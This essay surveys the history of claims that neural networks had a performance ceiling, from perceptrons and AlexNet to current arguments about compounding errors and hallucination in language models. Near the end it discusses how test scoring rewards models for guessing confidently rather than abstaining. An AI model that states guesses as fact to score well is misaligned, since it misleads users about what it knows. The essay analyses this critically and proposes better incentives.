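Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network had 650,000 units in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. In the contest, their entry's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed features.

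The 15.3% is the result of averaging seven networks, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the steps that led to it:

- One network, trained only on the contest's images, had an error of 18.2%.
- Five such networks, averaged, had an error of 16.4%.
- One network with an extra convolutional layer, trained first on all 15 million ImageNet photographs and then on the contest's images, had an error of 16.6%.
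- The five networks averaged with two of the pretrained kind had an error of 15.3%.

A single network was already eight points ahead of the runner-up. Training on twelve times as many images then improved the result by only 1.6 points, and the extra layer may account for some of that.

Labelled data alone had not been enough either. According to Understanding AI, support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. Fei-Fei Li, whose group had built ImageNet, began to wonder whether it was "too much for most algorithms to handle". Convolutional networks were not new. LeCun described one in 1998 that read documents and had seven layers, but it had only 60,000 weights, a thousandth of the number in the 2012 network. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and his co-authors called the dataset the "essential missing ingredient". It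 was the last to arrive, since Nvidia had opened its graphics cards to general programming three years before ImageNet came out in 2009. But arriving last does not make it the most important ingredient, and it did little for other methods in the first two contests.

The team also tested parts of the design separately. By the stricter measure, which counts only the first guess, the network had an error of 37.5% on the 2010 test images, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier published method.

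| Change to the network or its training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tanh instead of rectified units | six times as many passes to reach 25% training error, in a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10 |
| One middle convolutional layer removed | about 2 points worse |
| Half as many features in each convolutional layer, on one card | 1.7 points worse |
| One answer per test image instead of an average over ten crops | 1.5 points worse |
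| No scaling of each output by its neighbours' outputs | 1.4 points worse |
| No random changes to the colours of training images | over 1 point worse |
| Summaries of separate instead of overlapping patches | 0.4 points worse |
| No dropout | substantial overfitting, no figure |
| No shifted or mirrored training images | substantial overfitting, no figure |

No single change with a reported effect accounts for more than about a quarter of the 8.2-point lead. The two measures against overfitting may have mattered more, because without the shifted and mirrored images the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The comparison with a network that had half as many features also understates the value of size, because that network kept its large fully connected layers and so had almost as many weights.

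Several of these techniques changed how much computing time training took. If the sixfold speedup from rectified units carried over to the full network, each training run would have taken more than a month with tanh units. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using tanh units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but it let the network learn from fewer photographs than its size seemed to require.

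### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

The experiment that comes closest to isolating compute is two years older. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked why nobody had trained very large ordinary networks on MNIST. They suspected that backpropagation could train deep networks if it ran for longer than anyone had let it. So they used fully connected layers, tanh units and standard backpropagation, with no convolution, pretraining or momentum, and ran everything on one graphics card.

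| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record, from a more complicated method with pretraining, was 39. That difference is too small to prove much. The comparison with Simard and colleagues' fully connected network of 2003 is stronger evidence, because that network was also trained on warped digits but had only one hidden layer, and its error was twice as high. Both groups used backpropagation, so the main change in seven years was the size of network that researchers could train. The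 graphics card trained networks 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without it, the best network would have needed about six months of training.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, but their experiment did not quite isolate the effect of hardware. They deformed all 60,000 training digits afresh before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice, and they credited this nearly endless supply of examples for the good generalisation of a network with 12 million weights. The added computing power had therefore also increased the amount of training data. They also chose good starting weights, close to the size that Glorot and Bengio recommended in the same year. The smaller weights that researchers usually chose would have made the signal in the nine-layer network much weaker at the start.

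### The 1989 digit reader with later techniques

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network to see how much 33 years of later knowledge would improve it. The original images are lost, so he made a substitute by shrinking randomly chosen MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels, with the same number of images as the original, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Training had taken three days in 1989 and took 90 seconds on his laptop, without a graphics card. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes compared with the original's 102, so the substitute is close to the original data but not exact.

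He then added later techniques one after another without changing the network's size. Separately, he trained the 1989 version on 50,000 images.

| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 7,291 | 82 |
| With cross-entropy loss | 7,291 | 87 |
| Also with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight | 7,291 | 72 |
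| Also with images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the techniques, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Better techniques alone removed 61% of the mistakes, and more data alone removed 34%. This is the strongest evidence against the view that neural networks lacked only compute and data, because someone in 1989 could have had most of the improvement with the same images and the same network. Training with the better techniques takes almost four times as long, which would have meant about 12 days on LeCun's workstation.

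The results also show that the shares credited to data and technique depend on which is added first. If the techniques come first, they remove 50 mistakes and the extra data removes only 8 more. If the data comes first, it removes 28 and the techniques remove another 30. Shifting the images, which brought the largest single gain, is hard to classify because it is a technique that works by producing more examples.

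Training on more data also took more computing time. Karpathy's run made 100 passes over 50,000 images, or 5 million image presentations, 30 times as many as in 1989. That would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. The techniques also came from a great deal of trial and error, and a researcher who needs three days per run can try only about 120 ideas in a year. Karpathy's laptop could do 120 runs in three hours.

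These figures need some caution because the test set has only two thousand images, so a difference of five mistakes is probably noise, and because Karpathy checked every change against those same images. He did not train a larger version of the convolutional network, though he expected that any big further gain would need one, and therefore a bigger computer. He also noted that residual connections and normalisation help mainly in much larger networks, so this tiny one could not show their value. Rectified units on their own brought no substantial improvement here, although on CIFAR-10 they had cut training time to a sixth.

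### Three hundred million photographs

Vision research ran something like an accidental experiment in the five years after 2012, as networks and processors kept growing while nearly everyone trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* and measured what more data would add.

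"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) used a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labelled the images, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The paper compared a 101-layer residual network trained on these images and then on ImageNet with the same network trained on ImageNet alone.

| Network | Training images | Right category not among first five guesses |
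|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012, single network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Residual network, 101 layers | 1.2 million | 6.1% |
| The same, trained first on the Google images | 300 million, then 1.2 million | 5.3% |

With the data held constant, compute and technique had cut the error by two-thirds. Training on 250 times as much data then cut it by less than one more percentage point. The gain was larger when only the first guess counted, with accuracy rising from 77.5% to 79.2%, and larger still on other tasks. On a test of finding objects in photographs, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4, a bigger gain than researchers had recently achieved by doubling the number of layers in another network.

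Data still mattered. Sun and colleagues found that performance grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about as much as the last, and the first million photographs had already provided most of the gain. The benefit of the rest depended on the network. In the object test, the extra images added about 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.9 for one with 50. An earlier group had tried 100 million photographs with networks of the 2012 generation and seen no further improvement, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to the networks' small size.

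Compute limited the experiment too. Four passes through the 300 million images took two months on 50 graphics processors, so the team stopped there instead of making the planned ten, and they could not search for the best settings. They thought their results therefore underestimated the value of data. A later study with nearly 3 billion images, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), supports this view. The larger collection gave a better model even when the network stayed the same size. The improvement appeared before training had gone through 300 million images once, so the benefit did not come only from avoiding repeated images.

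### Techniques that pay off only at scale

If a technique helps a large network more than a small one, its contribution depends on the amount of compute, so the gains cannot be divided into separate shares for compute and technique. Language models are the best place to check this, because researchers have tried to measure how much compute each technique saves. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

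Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of that factor. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from LSTM networks to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 given by multiplying the separate gains.

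They then compared LSTM networks and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much arithmetic as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. This gap kept growing, and reached a factor of 352 when extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets. Chinchilla's better balance between weights and text contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together a factor of 2.6, which multiply to about 3,400. On this account, most of the measured progress came from scaling up two ideas, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance.

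In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds this plausible but objects to the extrapolation, which runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. The ceiling arguments also extrapolated from small networks to large ones, and this extrapolation deserves the same suspicion even though its conclusion is optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings for large LSTM networks might narrow the gap, since few people have looked for them.

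Small experiments can also mislead researchers about what will work at large scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes. Techniques they expected to help at any scale reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Techniques they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. A researcher with a small computer in 1995 would therefore have rejected some of the right ideas after a fair test. Ho also reports the opposite error, quoting a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

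Not every useful technique needed a huge computer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 techniques behind two leading open language models and estimated the arithmetic in the experiments that introduced them. About half needed less than the training run of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight graphics processors, though their training run still took hundreds of millions of times the arithmetic of LeCun's digit run in the 1980s. Barnett's estimates cover only the published experiments and leave out failures and the later work that confirmed a technique at full size.

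Technique may also have depended on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found techniques suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and that with fixed compute they might have found techniques suited to small training runs. Nobody can check this for the 1990s, but the LSTM cell fits the suggestion, since its inventors developed it on the workstations of the time.

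The value of data is similarly complicated, because data can improve in quality as well as quantity. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. In their largest runs, newer text reduced the arithmetic needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7, and the gains were mostly independent of each other. However, much of the newer text's advantage came from better filtering of web pages, which is itself a technique. The models were also tiny, and Patel thinks better designs are mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

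### The arguments and their remedies

Hinton's diagnosis holds up best for vision. Recognizing objects in photographs required a large network, which in turn required a fast processor and more labelled images than anyone had before ImageNet. The diagnosis is weaker for digits, where better technique could have removed most of the errors with the 1989 data. It does not fit the problem of remembering information over long sequences, where the remedy was the LSTM cell. Several other arguments rested on assumptions that had always been false, and compute mattered mainly because it let researchers discover this.

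| Argument | Part that failed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons cannot compute predicates of high order | that features stay fixed and see only a small part of the input | technique: training the hidden layers by backpropagation |
| Hill-climbing deteriorates on large networks | that a small random sample of inputs hides the slope of the error | compute and data, which made it possible to try |
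| Learning time explodes, as it does for parity | that practical tasks give as little partial evidence as parity | none for photographs; for parity itself, training on intermediate steps |
| Training is NP-complete | that practical data resembles the worst case and that the network has no units to spare | compute, for larger networks |
| Training gets stuck in local minima | that large networks end in minima much worse than the best one | compute, for spare weights |
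| The error signal vanishes over time | that a memory must be an attractor | technique: the LSTM cell, later attention |
| The error signal vanishes across layers | that the usual units and starting weights had to stay | technique: rectified units, better starting weights, normalisation, residual connections |
| There are too many weights for the examples | that the number of weights sets the number of examples needed, and that large training sets would never exist | data, helped by convolution and measures against overfitting |
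| An exact fit to the training data ruins predictions | that error keeps rising as the network grows | compute, for networks well beyond the size that just fits the data |
| There are too many connections for a chip | that each connection needs its own wire or device | compute: weights in ordinary memory and fast shared processors |

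## What past ceiling claims can show about new ones

People who hear a new ceiling argument often reply that the earlier ones failed too. This reply has four premises:

- Researchers argued that neural networks could not get beyond a certain size or level of performance, and later networks did.
- The arguments that people remember are typical of all arguments of this kind.
- The new argument shares whatever made the old ones fail.
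- It will fail soon enough to matter to the person asking.

The first premise is true, although most of the theorems survived. The others are much less secure.

The opposite inference is also common. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, reported encountering the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that this should inform present expectations. The two inferences rely on different parts of the same history.

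### Which claims people remember

A ceiling argument becomes famous when someone breaks through the ceiling. If a method stops where the critics expected, researchers usually move to another method and forget the argument. Nobody has counted how many of these arguments failed and how many held. If 6 of 20 failed, and people remembered those 6 but only 1 of the 14 that held, the failure rate would look like 86% instead of 30%.

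How reliable past ceiling claims look also depends on when someone judges them. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He argues that once a controversy closes, the winning view comes to look self-evident, and the losers find it increasingly hard to show that their case was ever plausible. LeCun told the podcast *Machine Learning* that when he searched the library for work on learning machines as an engineering student around 1980, he found almost nothing recent except obscure Japanese publications. Anyone who generalised from the record at that time would have concluded that ceiling arguments were reliable.

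Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority results from closing a controversy and so cannot be what closes it. That does not fit 2012 well, because the ImageNet contest scored every entry on the same unseen photographs and opinion changed after the scores came out. According to LeCun, papers that used neural networks could not get into the leading computer vision conference in 2012, but by 2014 papers had to use them to get in.

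Selection also affects judgements of people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews names several people who staked their careers on AI when he thought it a bad bet, and asks what he should learn from his mistake. He should probably learn something, but a fair test would include people who were equally sure of technologies that failed.

### Limits that held

Some ceilings held for the methods the arguments described. A perceptron whose features each cover a small patch still cannot decide whether a figure is connected. Researchers found uses for such machines within these limits. LeCun recalls that after the late 1960s people continued much the same work under other names, such as statistical pattern recognition. Bernard Widrow's field became adaptive filtering, which modems and mobile phones came to depend on.

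Ordinary recurrent networks still have the vanishing-gradient problem that Hochreiter identified in 1991. The networks that learn long-range dependencies have gates, attention or carefully controlled recurrent weights. Gradient descent also still fails to learn parity over many bits when the training data give only the final answers.

Several rival methods ran into limits too:

- **Boltzmann machines** are networks whose units switch on and off at random and which learn to generate data like their training data. Hinton worked on them for decades. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun calls the concept beautifully simple but adds that "it doesn't scale well".
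- **Structural pattern recognition** translated an image into a string of symbols and checked the string against a grammar. LeCun remembers it as the fashion of the early 1980s and "to some extent a giant failure".
- **Support vector machines** use fixed features, each of which measures how similar an input is to one training example. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning Lecture 13a*, call them a "clever reincarnation of Perceptrons". The plain version compares training examples in pairs, and ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs make about 720 billion pairs.

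The limit on support vector machines may be the least firm of these. In his talk *Fit Without Fear* at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, Mikhail Belkin presented kernel methods as a practical alternative to deep learning, if someone solves the "non-trivial challenges" of scaling them to modern datasets.

### How long the refuted claims stood

The table gives two dates for each claim, because a small counterexample often came years before a success that practitioners cared about.

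| Claim | Made | First counterexample | Success on a practical task | Years until that success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding layers to perceptrons is "sterile" | 1969 | 1986, backpropagation on small tasks | 1996, cheques | 27 |
| Hill-climbing will not work very well on large networks | 1988 | 2010, digits | 2012, ImageNet | 24 |
| Deep networks cannot learn from random starting weights | late 1980s | 2010, digits | 2012, ImageNet | about 23 |
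| A network needs about ten examples per weight | 1989 | 1996, faces | 2012, ImageNet | 23 |
| Large enough training sets for general perception exist "only in theory" | 1992 | 2009, release of ImageNet | 2012, ImageNet | 20 |
| A network cannot both store a bit securely and learn efficiently what to store | 1994 | 1997, the LSTM cell | 2005, speech sounds | 11 |

Each of the six claims held in practice for at least ten years after it was made. The record may therefore give some hope that a new ceiling will eventually be overcome, but little reason to expect this within the next five years.

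One network in one contest refuted four of the six claims, through a single combination of photographs, graphics processors and training techniques. Those four refutations are therefore not independent, and there are too few separate events to estimate precisely how often such claims fail.

The time between these claims and their refutations reflects neglect as well as difficulty. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* recounts that in the late 1980s extra hidden layers often seemed to bring no benefit. Many practitioners were reassured by a theorem that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function, which gave them a reason to stop trying to train deeper networks. LeCun believed in neural networks throughout, but he stopped working on them for about five years from 1996, after AT&T split up and the cheque-reading project dissolved. The patents on convolutional networks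 went to NCR, where, he says, nobody knew what such a network was.

A forecaster in 1997 could have known that Lawrence and colleagues had published their oversized face recogniser, that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published the LSTM cell, and that processors were getting faster every year. Nobody could have known that demand for video games would fund the right kind of chip, or that a research group would get millions of web photographs labelled. The forecaster could justifiably have concluded that the arguments had not shown large networks to be impossible, but could not have predicted when they would work.

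Expert opinion would have been a poor guide even in 2011. LeCun's group submitted a paper that year on a network that labelled every pixel of an image. He says that it matched the best results and ran 50 times faster than the runner-up, and that all three reviews were extremely negative. He had a stake in the paper, but a machine-learning conference then accepted it.

### The optimists' errors

The optimists have a poor record too. In July 1958 the US Navy presented Rosenblatt's perceptron to the press in Washington. Olazaran quotes the New York Times report that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, an IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 of 100 trials right. Olazaran points out that the machine measured similarity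 by how much two pictures overlapped, so it could not have told randomly placed triangles from squares of about the same size.

Press reports said Rosenblatt had predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one. He complained about the coverage, comparing the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Neural networks now do everything in the reported prediction. Whether he was right depends on whether a network with many trained layers counts as a later perceptron, and he could hardly be proved wrong because he gave no date.

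Rosenblatt's critics also made bold forecasts. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it.

The people who revived neural networks correctly expected the field to move towards learning from unlabelled data, but they were wrong about the training method it would need. LeCun says that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng were "all obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data, because they thought each layer had to learn something useful before backpropagation could work. This was itself an argument that plain backpropagation had a ceiling. Hinton still held it in 2007, but by 2012 he blamed the earlier failures mainly on a lack of scale. Part of his old view has held up. His 2012 lecture slides list backpropagation's need for labelled data as a fault, because almost all data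 is unlabelled. Language models avoid this problem by predicting the next word, but they train all their layers together.

Studies of forecasts do not show a steady bias that a reader could correct for. In Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the main finding is that old long-range forecasts teach little, because many are too vague to score and the facts needed to score them are often missing. Shorter forecasts are easier to check, and they err both ways:

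- *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was.
- The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.
- Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' predicted dates with events. They expected a program that could write simple sorting algorithms in Python in 2026, and it came in 2021. They expected one that beat the best players of Angry Birds in 2020, and it had not arrived when the magazine drew up its table.

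### The two bets of 1995

Researchers seldom state their expectations in a form that can be scored. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report in *Betting on Bets* that they asked AI researchers for scientific bets over several years and met "nearly universal silence". Two bets between Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik are rare exceptions.

Vapnik belonged to the Bell Labs research group that Jackel ran. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, lists LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Corinna Cortes among her colleagues there, so the group included leading figures in both neural networks and support vector machines. Jackel and Vapnik could see the same experiments. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a later abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues, groups both methods together as gradient-based learning algorithms.

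Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with explicit conditions and bounds, of why big networks trained by backpropagation on large datasets worked well. Vapnik bet that they would not, with a clause that he would still win if he found the explanation himself. In a second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks, and Jackel bet that people would.

Each man lost the bet he had proposed. In 2000, the best available theory was Bartlett's bound based on the size of the weights, which was far too loose to explain a deep network. Simon and colleagues still called the theory "primitive" in 2026. Jackel's optimistic forecast is now 26 years past its deadline, which is longer than most of the sceptics' claims lasted.

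Vapnik lost his bet because some researchers kept using neural networks. Banks were reading cheques with them, LeCun had gone back to them in 2002, and Simard and colleagues had used them to set a record on handwritten digits in 2003. But most machine-learning researchers had given up large networks by 2005. If Vapnik had bet on that instead, he would have won, and the win would have looked like good evidence for his view until 2012. In 2007 the NIPS organisers still turned down a workshop on deep learning, which LeCun and his colleagues then held anyway.

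Jackel thought an explanation of why large networks worked would follow their success, and Vapnik thought users would drop a method nobody could explain. Instead, people kept using large networks without an explanation. LeCun considers it "completely wrong methodologically" to prefer a method because its theory is easier when another works better. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that Vapnik still criticised deep learning as ad hoc ten years after his bet fell due.

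### Questions that separate weak arguments from strong ones

Anyone who knows which of the old arguments failed can find questions that separate them from the ones that held up. The three questions below deserve some trust because critics could have asked them at the time, and in several cases did.

A result about a method's limits may not cover modified versions of the method, though this does not guarantee that anyone will find a modification that works. The perceptron theorems do not cover networks with a second layer of weights, and Minsky and Papert knew in 1967 that such a network could compute parity. The 1994 trade-off covers only memories that rely on attractors, and Hochreiter's 1991 thesis had already described a unit that did not need one. By contrast, the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on learning hidden parities covers every network architecture, and researchers got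 around it by changing what the training data contained.

**Does the argument concern the worst case or the typical case?** The arguments from NP-completeness, the exponential number of local minima and the VC bounds all concern the worst case. Evidence about typical cases has to come from natural data at several sizes. Dauphin and Bengio provided such evidence when they measured diminishing returns on ImageNet, but they tested only one way of building and training a network, so their result didn't show that other networks would have the same limit.

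A claim that neural networks are limited by some resource may fail if that resource is still growing. The DARPA panel of 1988 was right that machine vision would not arrive before 2000, but it greatly underestimated how fast processors would improve. Geman and colleagues treated the supply of labelled examples as fixed just before photographs became plentiful on the web. But growth helps little if the task's demand for the resource rises much faster. If learning parity takes four times as long with each added input, as Tesauro and Janssens measured, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only five more inputs in the same time.

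## Present claims that AI has a ceiling

Arguments that AI has a ceiling now mostly concern large language models, which write an answer one token at a time. Critics argue that errors accumulate in long answers, that false statements are mathematically unavoidable, that reasoning collapses on large puzzles, and that human-written text, power, chips or money will run out. Each argument starts from something researchers have proved, measured or projected with some care. As with the older arguments, the weak point is usually the premise that links this finding to a ceiling.

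### Errors that pile up

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models are bound to fail at long answers. He calls them "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", in a phrase that *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) quotes. The argument runs as follows:

- At every step there is some probability e that the model writes a token that takes the answer off course.
- After such a token, the model cannot get back on course.
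- An answer of n steps is therefore right with a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.
- Training can lower e but never bring it to zero, so answers beyond some length will almost always fail.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) illustrates the claim that errors compound with length. At an error rate of 1% per token, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being entirely correct. The table extends this calculation.

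| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An answer ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower to keep the same chance of success. This follows from multiplying the chances of success at each step, the same kind of product that makes a gradient vanish over many time steps. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every step is equally risky, errors are independent and no error can be corrected.

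The first assumption is clearly false. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context, and proposes that errors come mainly from a small number of key tokens. If the number of key tokens grows with the square root of the length, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 of them. A model that gets 1% of those wrong and almost none of the others has a 37% chance of getting the whole text right, whereas the original formula gives practically zero. The paper allows for several growth rates, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on which one is right.

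Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not necessarily make long outputs more reliable, because one error can make the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which the chance of failure at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. Here q is the chance of failure when everything so far is correct, and c measures how much earlier errors hurt. With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the chance of failure rises to about 0.27% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. Nobody has fitted these numbers to a real LLM, but the example shows that LeCun's formula can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

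The argument therefore depends mostly on whether errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that "an early local error cannot be rolled back by the model itself". The wrong token does stay in the text, but the model can still write that the last step was wrong and redo it, and only the final answer has to be right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* calls such corrections routine.

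They are not reliable, though. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it should be easy to get right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* reports that models often got this digit wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, and did better when the earlier digits they received were correct. The paper suggests that a model's internal state can register that the text so far is wrong, and that the model may then continue with more wrong text.

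Adding a separate checker reduces errors far more than using a better writer does. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a checker catches 99% of the errors and sends them back, about 0.001% of the steps remain wrong. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises from 37% to 99%. The gain is much smaller if the checker is the same model and misses its own mistakes.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a newer and more careful version of the argument. It proves an upper limit on how well any model can do on a task when the answer is treated as a single object, then examines how quickly the chance of success falls when the model writes token by token. An answer is acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer. For a computer program, the distance could be the number of failed tests. This is a fairer standard than getting every token right,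 since two very different programs can pass the same tests. But the decline with length still assumes that every token after an error builds on corrupted text.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also limits the argument. It separates the training goal, predicting the next token, from the practice of writing in one pass from left to right. It argues that snowballing errors show only how a model can fail to carry out a plan while writing, so they are a weakness of that practice and don't limit what a model can learn.

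The results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with the original claim. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed this version, but that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased in mid-November. At 500 tokens per page and an error rate of 0.1% per token, the formula gives a text of that length about a 1 in 10²⁴⁹ chance of being right. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers by the third day of its run.

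Both proofs have a version in Lean, a computer language in which a program verifies every step. Lean rejects any invalid step, so errors in a formal proof can be caught and fixed. The successes therefore refute the premise that errors are permanent in work that a machine can check. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically, such as planning a research project.

### Proofs that models must state falsehoods

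A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, concluded that it is "impossible to eliminate hallucination in LLMs". They treat both the model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, and count any difference between the two as a hallucination.

Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. All possible models are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as are the questions. The right answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question. If each model appears in the list infinitely often, each is wrong on infinitely many questions.

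Xu and colleagues prove that no model can match every possible truth. Their proof constructs the truth specifically so that the models get it wrong, so it does not establish that models must be wrong about anything people want to know. They argue that the limit carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is strictly true, but the limit applies equally to a pocket calculator and to any other computer program. To infer a ceiling on AI from this limit, one must also assume that the unavoidable errors are common or important. The theorem does not show this because, like the NP-completeness results, it covers only the worst case.

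The reply *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its importance. The two positions are compatible because a model that errs on one question in a billion would still be wrong on infinitely many questions in an infinite set, but few users would ever see a mistake. This argument depends on having enough good training data to make errors that rare.

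*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a statistical argument that is closer to practice. It shows that the goals of ordinary training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, because some facts follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has seen the date too rarely cannot tell it from 364 other plausible dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The argument does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and the paper also applies it to models that reason or search the web. Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

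*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala contains no notion of truth beyond the source documents. A statement counts as a fact if the source could have produced it, so a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. By this definition, a model that discovers something new is hallucinating. The framework's theorems describe the tension between copying a source and going beyond it, and they limit accuracy only if the source contains everything that is true.

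Most of these results apply only to systems that must give an answer, or whose abstentions count as wrong. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, and a useful one could answer only when it is confident. Some limit remains, because no program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether a given program will ever stop running. A system that is never wrong must abstain on some of these questions. The same is true of people if their reasoning is computable.

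Kalai and colleagues fault the tests for discouraging models from abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Developers can change these incentives, although a model also has to estimate its own confidence well.

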